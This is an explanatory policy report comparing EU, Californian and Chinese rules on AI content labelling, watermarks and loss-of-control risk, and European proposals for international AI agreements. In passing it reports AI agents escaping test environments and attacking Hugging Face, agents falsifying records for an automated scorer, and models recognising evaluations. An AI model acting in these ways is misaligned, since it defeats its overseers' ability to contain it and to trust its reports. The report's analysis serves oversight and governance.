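Lower belief in true claims is a particular problem for the EU's approach. The AI Act requires labels that describe how an item was made, which researchers distinguish from labels that warn that it may mislead. If people take an AI label to mean that the content is false, they may ignore an accurate storm warning that carries one. Studies have found that people are often confused about what AI labels mean, which makes that mistake more likely. According to Hamit, Google has warned that overlapping labels and legal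 notices could add to the confusion.

How much viewers should trust unlabelled videos depends on how many deepfakes escape labelling. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 realistic videos are deepfakes and that a platform labels 33 of them, the rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, without labelling any real videos by mistake. That leaves 67 deepfakes among 967 unlabelled videos, so the absence of a label should reduce a viewer's suspicion only slightly, from 10% to 6.9%. If the platform labelled 90 of the deepfakes, the figure would fall to 1.1%, and viewers would have much better reason to trust unlabelled videos. Labels are most likely to mislead people when platforms miss many deepfakes and viewers assume that they catch them all.

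Labels can also reduce engagement with a post, according to two 2026 studies in the same review. This might be welcome for a fake video of a politician. But platforms still depend partly on creators to disclose their use of AI, and creators who expect a label to shrink their audience have a reason not to. Automatic labelling avoids this problem if platforms read the marks.

### Whether the layers make up for one another

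Nemecek and colleagues conclude that outsiders can't verify the text watermarks companies have deployed, and they consider this a more serious failure than any weakness in the technology. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude's answers with and without the watermark, inspect its settings or confirm that the company doesn't assign separate keys to individual customers. The researchers want companies to publish matched samples and settings, and accredited auditors to examine the keys. They also call for a common testing method and detectors that work across companies.

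Their criticism is persuasive about the public but less fair to the Code, which they say specifies none of these things. Under the Code, signatories must make their watermark detection interoperable by February 2027, measure their error rates, and give authorities documentation and access on request. An official could therefore check claims that a customer has to take on trust, but would have no common benchmark for judging those claims.

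Bontcheva and colleagues argue that layered techniques compensate for one another's weaknesses, so authorities should judge a provider's marks and detectors as a whole. In a hypothetical case where metadata survives 30% of uploads, a watermark survives 80%, and the two fail independently, at least one survives in 1 − (0.7 × 0.2) = 86% of cases. In the upload test, watermarks remained readable on files whose metadata the platforms had removed, which supports this reasoning.

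The second layer helps only if someone checks for it. TikTok lists C2PA metadata among the signals it uses to detect AI content, but it lists no outside company's watermark, so a watermark that survives an upload may do nothing for TikTok's viewers. The reply is weakest for plain text, which has only one layer. If an editor rewrites a quarter of a chatbot's article, the provider has no other way to identify the text as AI-generated unless it has kept a log, and the Code makes logging optional.

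## How American and Chinese rules compare

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to guard against loss of control or to mark AI-generated content. Its nearest equivalents to the EU's rules are state laws, especially California's. China has had binding national labelling rules since September 2025, almost a year before the EU's took effect, but it deals with loss of control mostly through guidance.

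### California's law on catastrophic risk

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

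- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The last item is California's version of loss of control. It specifies whose control matters, which the EU's Safety Code does not. If an agent stopped obeying the hospital that used it, the item would apply even if the developer could still switch the agent off. But the law's minimum harm excludes most events that the Safety Code's definition can cover, such as a coding agent wiping one company's database. The $1 billion figure is fairly close to the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues used to separate a "deviation" from a "bounded" loss of control.

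California's SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. This gives the public more information than the Safety Code, whose signatories publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce risk. However, SB 53 lets developers decide most of the substance. For example, the framework must describe the developer's approach to outside evaluators, but the developer need not hire any. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the Safety Code's rule against releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable, although a company that included such a rule in its own framework would be legally required to follow it.

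SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company never releases. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a large enough model, whether or not it plans to sell the model. Large developers must cover internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. A research model like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face would therefore fall more clearly under California's law than under the EU's, if it was large enough.

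California's threshold for "large enough" is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, although California also counts later fine-tuning. Halden, the hypothetical company whose model took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would have to train it on about 83 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion to reach that level. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from May 2026 that put three models above California's threshold and about 15 between the two thresholds. By those estimates, the EU's rules covered about 18 models and California's covered three, though both totals leave out models whose training outsiders cannot estimate.

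Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July attack injured nobody. Developers must also report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, but apparently with an automated scorer in mind, so it is doubtful that this ground would apply. The EU's list of serious incidents does not set a minimum number of casualties.

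California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of turnover for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million for the same company. Carlucci and colleagues argue that neither system defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

### Laws in other states

In *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam lists laws in New York, Illinois and Connecticut. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

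According to CSIS, New York and Illinois both include loss of control and use California's threshold of 50 people. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The audits in Illinois go further than the AI Act, which lets developers evaluate their own models, and arguably further than the Safety Code, which excuses a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. In September 2026 California also enacted two laws that set standards for independent audits and assessments of AI systems, as MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports.

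State legislators have been less willing to require a shutdown mechanism. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

### The federal position

President Trump has tried to restrain state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. In December 2025 he told federal agencies, by executive order, to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws and to consider withholding grants from states that have them, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, objected that "an executive order can't block states". He was broadly right, because a president can't override a state law without authority from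 Congress or the Constitution. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Justice Department has since folded its AI task force into a broader one. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* describes the new task force's duties as mainly coordinating prosecutions and civil cases involving AI.

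Congress can override state AI laws but hasn't done so. It dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on them in 2025. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while requiring audits of the largest developers every six months. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the freeze concentrated on laws that specifically regulate model development. SB 53 is such a law. California's law on marking content would have been harder to classify, because it regulates what a generator produces but requires the developer to build in the mark.

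For now the administration relies on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but a company that missed these dates would not be breaking the law. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the controls are partly meant to stop models accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", which happened in July.

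The US government is somewhat firmer in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. CSIS reports that in June the government used export controls to block people who aren't US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

Under the licensing system in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Two other proposals, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. None of the three would override stronger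 state laws. Trahan's position has therefore changed a good deal since June, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

Other bills are more specific. *Legislation to control AI is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026) describes an AI Kill Switch Act that would require the shutdown capability that the states have avoided and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control. The bill's definition of loss of control, quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. This wording is much closer to the Safety Code's than to California's.

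All of these are proposals, and bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be introduced again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 seats in the Senate fall short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

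### China's guidance on loss of control

China's main document on loss of control over AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. A national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards published it on 15 September 2025 with the support of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework doesn't rule out an unexpected leap in AI's abilities, after which a system might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. It says people should keep the final say over what AI systems do.

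The Safety Code also covers several of these concerns, including self-replication and the pursuit of power. It doesn't cover self-awareness, since what it calls self-reasoning is an ability that developers can test.

The Framework is guidance, so companies can't be fined for ignoring it. It may still matter, because the same committee can turn its recommendations into technical standards. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding but very general. It commits the state to improving AI ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. Its article on AI sets no threshold for dangerous models and doesn't specify how developers should test whether they can control one.

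Chinese officials have a form of control before release that the AI Office lacks. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. These checks deal largely with what the service might tell people. The rules exclude AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they wouldn't cover a test of an unreleased research model.

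### Who must mark and label content

California's AI Transparency Act began as SB 942 in 2024. A second law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), moved the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms, websites that host AI generators, and camera makers. The duties for companies that run generators are now in force. Platforms' duties start on 1 January 2027, in a revised version that the legislature passed in August 2026 and the governor signed on 30 September.

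China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory technical standard. Four government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the Measures.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Providers of generative systems and professional deployers | Providers with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users; from 2027, large platforms and hosts of downloadable generators; from 2028, camera makers | Providers of AI services to the public, platforms, app stores and users who publish AI content |
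| What triggers the duty | Generating text, images, audio or video; publishing a deepfake or certain texts on public matters | Generating or altering images, audio or video, but not text | Generating text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required | Required in the file's metadata; watermarks encouraged |
| Visible mark | Required for deepfakes and some texts | The provider must offer one, but the user can leave it out | Required where content could confuse or mislead the public |
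| Duties of platforms | None under the AI Act | From 2027, detect and display data about origin, and not knowingly remove it | Check metadata, label AI content and add the platform's own details |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small companies) | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Set by other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law |

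One continuing violation in California would cost about $1.8 million over a year. The total could be far higher if courts treated every unmarked video as a separate violation, but the daily penalty rule is unclear about how to count violations.

California will soon be stricter than the EU about preserving marks after publication. The Commission only encourages platforms to keep metadata, and most of it was lost when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested uploads. California's September law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping data about origin from content that people upload or download, as far as this is technically feasible. The law covers only marks that follow widely adopted standards, so it might not protect a company's private watermark.

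The rule for websites that host AI generators is also unusually broad. From January 2027, they may not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the required marks, even if people download it and run it on their own computers. Users could still disable the marking software after downloading the generator.

Chinese platforms must act even when a file has no mark. If its metadata shows that AI made it, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the use of AI, the platform uses a less certain label. If neither is present but the platform finds signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. These rules catch some files that the EU system would miss, but they also allow a platform to cast doubt on a genuine recording.

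### One video in three places

Suppose a hotel company makes a 30-second advertisement in which a realistic but invented woman walks through one of its lobbies. The generator it uses has several million users and is available to the public in all three places. The company posts the video on a large social network in each.

**In the EU**, the generator's provider must mark the video in a form that software can read. The hotel company must add a visible label, because the Commission treats realistic videos of invented people as deepfakes. Under the AI Act, the social network has no duty to label the video.

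**In California**, the provider must embed a hidden mark in the video and offer the hotel company a visible one. The company can decline the visible mark, though other laws on misleading advertising still apply. From January, the social network must show viewers any standard data about the video's origin and let them inspect it.

**In China**, the provider must put a clear notice on the opening frame and near the video player, and record the use of AI in the metadata. The hotel company must declare that AI made the video and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform checks the metadata and adds its own notice.

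In China, the characters in the visible notice must be at least 5% as tall as the frame's shorter side, or 54 pixels in a standard high-definition video, and must stay on screen for at least two seconds. A hotel company can ask the provider for a copy without the visible notice. The provider may agree if the company accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must then record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months.

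### Whether one mark could serve all three

The hotel company could use one file everywhere, but the file would need several marks.

The rules overlap most on signed metadata. California requires the hidden mark to include the generator's name, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The mark must also name the provider. A C2PA record can hold all of this and the statement the EU most needs, that AI made the video. China requires similar information, but in its own metadata field, called "AIGC". A provider could write both records into the same file.

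China's metadata rules could conflict with C2PA. A Chinese platform must add its own name and a content number to a file's metadata, but C2PA's signature depends on the file staying the same. Unless the platform signs the file again, the change would normally cause the original C2PA check to fail.

An invisible watermark would help with compliance in both the EU and California. The Content Code calls for one in addition to metadata, and California's hidden mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Metadata alone is unlikely to meet that standard because a screenshot removes it. In China a watermark is optional and can't replace the metadata field.

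One visible label could also cover the 30-second advertisement. It might combine the EU icon with the Chinese words for "AI-generated", at the size China requires, and stay on screen throughout. The company could use it voluntarily in California. The label wouldn't work as well for a feature film, because EU law allows a less obtrusive notice for artistic works and a large label in two languages would spoil the opening scene.

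California doesn't require a mark on AI-generated text, so a shared mark could not cover text. A newspaper that wanted to check a Californian chatbot's answer would have to rely on any marking the company does voluntarily or to comply with EU rules.

### What each government wants from the marks

The EU's rules mainly aim to protect people from deception and its effects on their rights, whereas California gives consumers information and mostly leaves them to decide how to use it. The EU's rules identify AI-generated content, but California also wants people to be able to show that a real photograph is real. From 2028, California will require new cameras and phones to record by default which device took a picture and when, as far as this is technically feasible. An analysis by the California Senate describes fakes that are almost impossible to distinguish from authentic content and presents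 this requirement as the start of "a paper trail of authenticity".

China's labelling rules have mixed purposes. The Measures refer to protecting people's rights and the public interest, and regulators have presented labelling as a response to rumours and fraud. People in China need protection from faked video calls as much as people in Europe do. But the Measures build on earlier rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. Other rules require providers to verify users' identities. When a video also carries a provider code and a content number, officials have a better chance of identifying who made it, whether a fraudster or a critic of the government.

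The marks can be traced to users without containing a name, because the provider keeps the records that connect them. The Commission, by contrast, says that EU providers shouldn't process information about a content's creator in order to mark it. California's law separates data about the system from data that could identify a person, and platforms don't have to display the identifying data. Similar metadata can therefore expose users to different risks, depending on who can demand the records that link it to them.

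### Whether EU rules spread abroad

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the influence of EU rules outside the EU. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several, or other governments may copy the rules.

The best evidence that companies follow EU labelling rules outside the EU comes from text watermarks. California doesn't require them, yet Anthropic announced its watermark in the month the EU duty began and applies it to supported models worldwide, perhaps partly for reasons other than the duty. OpenAI faced the same duty but turns on its text watermark automatically only in the EU.

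This split makes sense because a watermark is a software setting that can depend on the user's location. Safety testing is harder to divide. If an EU assessment shows that a developer's model tries to copy itself, the finding also applies to the model it sells in Texas. The developer would probably fix the fault everywhere, although it could release the model in the United States first. Companies can also avoid EU rules by staying out of the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a planned version of its Llama model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

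There is less evidence that governments have copied the EU. CSIS finds that American state laws and the Safety Code have a lot in common, including safety frameworks and risk assessments, but it doubts that Brussels caused this and calls the process coevolution. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the 10²⁶ threshold that most state bills use, and the EU's negotiators drew on that order when writing their own rules. Many of the same experts also worked on both American and EU rules. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 before helping to write the Safety Code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the general-purpose code and the California report that preceded SB 53.

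That account is persuasive for the rules on dangerous models, though it doesn't rule out EU influence, since experts can carry ideas in both directions. It also doesn't cover labelling. California moved the start of its AI Transparency Act to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's duties, possibly to make compliance easier. But the two laws differ too much in content for California's to be a copy.

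China is a poor example of the Brussels effect. Its rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technologies such as face-swapping and voice cloning, have required labels since January 2023, a year and a half before the AI Act became law. Chinese officials could have known of the idea from the Commission's 2021 proposal for a duty to disclose deepfakes, but they put it into practice first and gave platforms a much larger role.

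Californian law may soon influence Europe in turn. If Instagram or YouTube has to stop stripping metadata for Californians in January 2027, the simplest solution may be to stop everywhere, which would better protect the EU's own marks for Europeans.

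## European proposals for an agreement with the United States and China

On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament held a debate entitled "Strengthening the global governance of Artificial Intelligence", according to fakti.bg's *Christian Vigenin*. Soares reports broad support for cooperating with the United States and China. Several speakers compared the potential dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons. They disagreed about what cooperation should involve, with proposals ranging from talks with China to an international inspection regime.

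### What members proposed in October

Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, made the most modest proposal. "We have to start talking to people that we don't agree with," he said, meaning China and sometimes the United States. Governments could begin such talks without a treaty or a new institution, but talks alone would not bind them.

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wanted the EU to convene a global forum of the United States, China and other major technological powers. He rejected self-regulation by AI companies, so he presumably hoped the forum would lead to rules, though a forum cannot impose rules by itself.

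Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, called for a binding "strategic AI restraint treaty" like past arms control treaties. He would build it on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 and which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for the risk that models copy themselves or train other models, and should use watermarks or similar techniques to identify AI-generated content where technically feasible. The code therefore touches on both loss of control and marking. To turn it into the treaty Lagodinsky proposed, governments would have to make it binding and persuade China, which isn't in the G7, to accept rules it had no part in writing.

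Axel Voss, a German conservative, made the most demanding proposal. He wanted an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It would include mandatory tests before AI systems enter the market, notification of incidents, and liability requirements. These tests would have missed the research model behind most of July's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. The duty to notify could have applied to the attack, but only after OpenAI had discovered it.

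| Proposal | What governments would do | What AI developers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with China and the United States (McNamara) | Meet and exchange views | Nothing |
| A global forum (Agius Saliba) | Attend, and perhaps negotiate rules | Nothing at first |
| A restraint treaty (Lagodinsky) | Accept binding rules and enforce them at home | Follow those rules |
| An inspection regime (Voss) | Accept international inspection | Submit systems for testing, report incidents and accept liability |

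Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, doubted that Europe could lead such an effort from its current position. According to Soares, she argued that Europe can't expect to shape global rules unless it is also a leader in building the technology. Lagodinsky replied that reports of agents escaping their test environments were a reason to strengthen safeguards. When a Polish member asked the Bulgarian Socialist Christian Vigenin about Europe's lag, he conceded that Europe wasn't number one in AI but predicted that others would follow its rules.

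The history of nuclear weapons partly contradicts Kokalari. Ireland, which has neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear power stations, proposed the 1961 United Nations resolution that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it. Europe could likewise propose an AI agreement without leading the industry, but would find it much harder to get the United States and China to sign.

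Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, pointed to existing forums, including the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. He said the EU wanted to work more with others on model evaluation, verification, peer review and AI security. His position was closer to McNamara's request for talks than to Voss's proposal for inspectors.

### Parliament's call for a non-proliferation agreement

In October, Parliament's constitutional affairs committee backed a proposal for an AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. The full Parliament adopted its own position three weeks later, on 12 November, when it passed the resolution containing the proposal by 405 votes to 133. The Brussels Times reports that members want the EU to take a leading role and want an international agreement on technologies with global security and societal implications. That wording is broad enough to include loss of control,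 but also many other issues.

The resolution is not binding, as TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı* points out. Parliament can't open treaty negotiations either. The Commission normally recommends them, the Council of the EU authorises them, and Parliament gives or refuses its consent at the end. National security remains each member state's responsibility, so an EU treaty on commercial AI wouldn't automatically cover AI built by, for example, the French armed forces.

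In a May 2026 resolution on AI and trade, Parliament had asked for something easier to negotiate, a "global minimum floor of protections" against the most serious risks. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* summarises the resolution, which passed by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions. Countries could keep different laws above such a floor, as the United States and the EU do now. The resolution also focuses on cooperation with "like-minded partners", a phrase that doesn't normally include China.

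### Which nuclear agreement AI would need

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five countries count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and allow the IAEA to check that they comply. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

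If governments copied that bargain for AI, the United States and China would keep their most capable models, and most other countries would promise not to build similar ones. MEPs can't intend this, because in the same November resolution they call for scaling up European technology and for "strategic autonomy" across the AI value chain. Countries that want to catch up have little reason to sign a treaty that stops newcomers.

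The IAEA is also a weaker model for an AI agency than it seems. The five nuclear-weapon states accept its inspections only at civilian sites that they volunteer. An AI agency with the same powers would have the weakest inspection rights in the United States and China, where it would need them most.

Lagodinsky's comparison with arms control fits better. In Cold War arms-control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their own weapons, which is roughly what American and Chinese AI developers would have to do. The American and Chinese governments could negotiate such limits without the EU, so this comparison implies a smaller role for Europe than the "leading" one Parliament wants.

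### What inspectors would count

Nuclear inspectors count material, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb. Uranium is difficult to enrich, instruments can measure it, and a given kilogram can only be in one place at a time.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is computing power. Halden, the hypothetical developer of a programming agent, used 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model. If each of its chips performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, the training takes:

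(1.8 × 10²⁵) / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 4.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 520,000 chip-days

With 10,000 chips, Halden would finish in 52 days and draw more than 10 megawatts of electricity. Inspectors could find a building that uses that much power and count its chips. If Halden split the work among ten sites with 1,000 chips each, each site would be harder to notice, but the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data. If better methods later made it possible to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, 1,000 chips could do it in the same 52 days. A limit on computing therefore needs regular revision, which the EU has already found difficult with its own threshold.

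Inspectors also cannot tell from the chips alone what a company is using them for, since the same chips can be used to forecast the weather, answer customers or train a model that improves itself. The trained model is even harder to track. At two bytes each, 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a thief can copy them without removing the original.

Counting chips would not have prevented the July incident. OpenAI failed to isolate its test and monitor the agents, and an inspector could have discovered this only by examining how the company worked. The nuclear equivalent is a failure of safety rather than the diversion of material to weapons. The main treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations, the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, relies on governments reviewing one another's reports. Both the United States and China belong to it. Síkela's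 mention of peer review suggests a similar approach, which would be weaker than Voss's inspections but much easier to accept.

### Whether anyone can check software

If an agreement allowed companies to train large models but not to use AI to make the next model more capable, an inspector would need to know which model a company trained, how, and what the model can do.

The first part is manageable. A company can calculate a hash for each version of a model, as image generators do for signed metadata. If it later shows inspectors a different version, the hashes won't match.

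To check how a company trained a model, inspectors need evidence from the hardware. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model's parameters during training, and that the company give inspectors a description of the whole run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training, rather than months of it, to see whether they arrived at the saved records. The method depends on knowing where the relevant chips are and on the chips being tamper-proof. The Centre for Future Generations' *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* likewise argues that the EU needs security mechanisms in both hardware and software to ensure that AI developers comply with security standards.

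A model's capabilities are the hardest thing to check. Evaluations show how it behaved in particular tests, and a model may recognise those tests. Better evidence would require close access to the model, which is what a government would least want to give a rival. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment without learning how to build a warhead, but AI inspectors who examined a model's parameters could learn, and perhaps steal, almost everything of value in it.

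The ban in this example would also be difficult to define. An agent that fixes a fault in a company's training software at an engineer's request has helped to build the next model, but few people would call that self-improvement, whereas most would use the term if thousands of agents designed and ran the experiments with little supervision. A treaty would have to draw a line between these cases that inspectors could recognise.

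An agreement on marking AI-generated content would be much easier to check than one on dangerous AI. Governments could test each other's generators as Rijsbosch and colleagues did, without entering any company's offices. But the proposals Soares describes from the October debate are about dangerous AI, not labelling.

### What each side would gain

Rival countries have a stronger common interest in preventing loss of control over AI than in most kinds of disarmament. A model that nobody can control would threaten even the country that built it, whereas a nuclear weapon mainly threatens its owner's enemies. How much this matters depends on how likely the rivals think loss of control is.

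Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that getting ahead in AI is worth 10 points to a government and that a catastrophic loss of control would cost it 100. Its rival has agreed to pause. If the government secretly continues and the chance of catastrophe is 2%, its expected gain is:

10 − (0.02 × 100) = 8 points

A selfish government would therefore cheat. If the chance were 15%, the result would be −5, and the government would want to stop even without a treaty. Inspections matter in the first case. If a government that is caught loses 20 points, for example through sanctions, catching 40% of cheats reduces the expected gain to zero (8 − 0.4 × 20). Verification doesn't have to be perfect, because catching somewhat more than 40% would be enough.

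Governments do not know the real probability of losing control over AI. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible", and a government that doubts the danger will see a pause in AI development as an advantage for its rival. It may also suspect that a rival who talks about safety is trying to slow its progress.

### Smaller steps

Romansky (2025) argues in *Lessons from the EU on confidence-building measures around artificial intelligence* that AI's rapid change, its civilian and military uses and its effect on strategic calculations have contributed to a deadlock in global negotiations on military AI. Romansky suggests confidence-building measures instead. These are practical steps, such as exchanging information or giving advance notice of exercises, that make misunderstandings less likely without limiting what each side may own.

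Incident notification would be a good subject for an agreement. If an American company's AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and might reasonably think the US government had ordered it. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation. Both governments would benefit even if neither trusted the other's long-term intentions.

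This too has a nuclear precedent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had negotiated a convention that requires countries to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. Under a similar agreement on AI, a government still couldn't report an escape that the developer hadn't noticed, a weakness that events in July exposed.

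### What the EU's leaders have done

EU leaders have said more about loss of control since the summer but have not proposed a treaty on it. On 6 and 7 July, Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke for the EU at a UN meeting in Geneva. In his statement, published as EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), he warned of a "race to the bottom" and listed harm to children, attacks on power grids, energy use and threats to creative work, but did not mention AI escaping human control. The week of the Hugging Face attack began on 7 July, the second day of the meeting.

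Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports on the State of the Union speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gave to Parliament on 16 September. She spoke of agents escaping the environments built to contain them and of alarm among developers since the Hugging Face incident. She also warned about self-improving models and said the heads of the most advanced AI companies had told the EU that it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models".

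Von der Leyen quoted the companies approvingly but didn't propose a law or a limit. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the official summary of her initiatives, promises a meeting with the main frontier laboratories on how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". It also promises further work with "like-minded partners" on evaluating models, verification and early warning. Help Net Security names Canada and the UK as partners. Von der Leyen also proposed widening the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance covering areas including AI and cybersecurity.

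This plan avoids the hardest negotiations. The EU can work with Canada and the UK fairly easily, and it can speak to American companies without winning over the American government. But neither Canada nor the UK can make developers in California or China slow down, and the companies can change their minds. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, complained in the October debate that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". She was referring to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Von der Leyen had echoed his call to "pace the frontier".

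António Costa, the president of the European Council, said at the UN General Assembly later in September that a few large companies can't be left to regulate AI, according to CNN Chile's *La IA no puede estar regulado por unas pocas grandes empresas globales*, a report from the Spanish news agency EFE. He said people must always keep control and set a safe pace of development, and he wanted the UN to have a central role in setting rules. Costa agrees with von der Leyen about the pace, but he started with governments rather than the companies she had started with.

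### The Dublin summit

The heads of state or government held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. dnoticias.pt's *Líderes reúnem-se na próxima semana em Dublin para debater Inteligência Artificial* (2026) quotes Costa's letter of invitation, which planned two sessions. Leaders would first discuss investment and competitiveness with Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, and then safety and society with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned of profound risks to humanity. Costa specifically included Europe's contribution to international governance of advanced AI safety on the agenda.

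Before the meeting, von der Leyen said leaders would also discuss the possibility of AI escaping control, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Von der Leyen*. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that Estonia and Finland asked for a joint EU arrangement for responding to serious AI incidents. Such an arrangement would be useful whether or not other powers sign an agreement. If an AI agent attacked companies in several member states at once, someone would need to collect the evidence and speak to the developer on behalf of all those affected.

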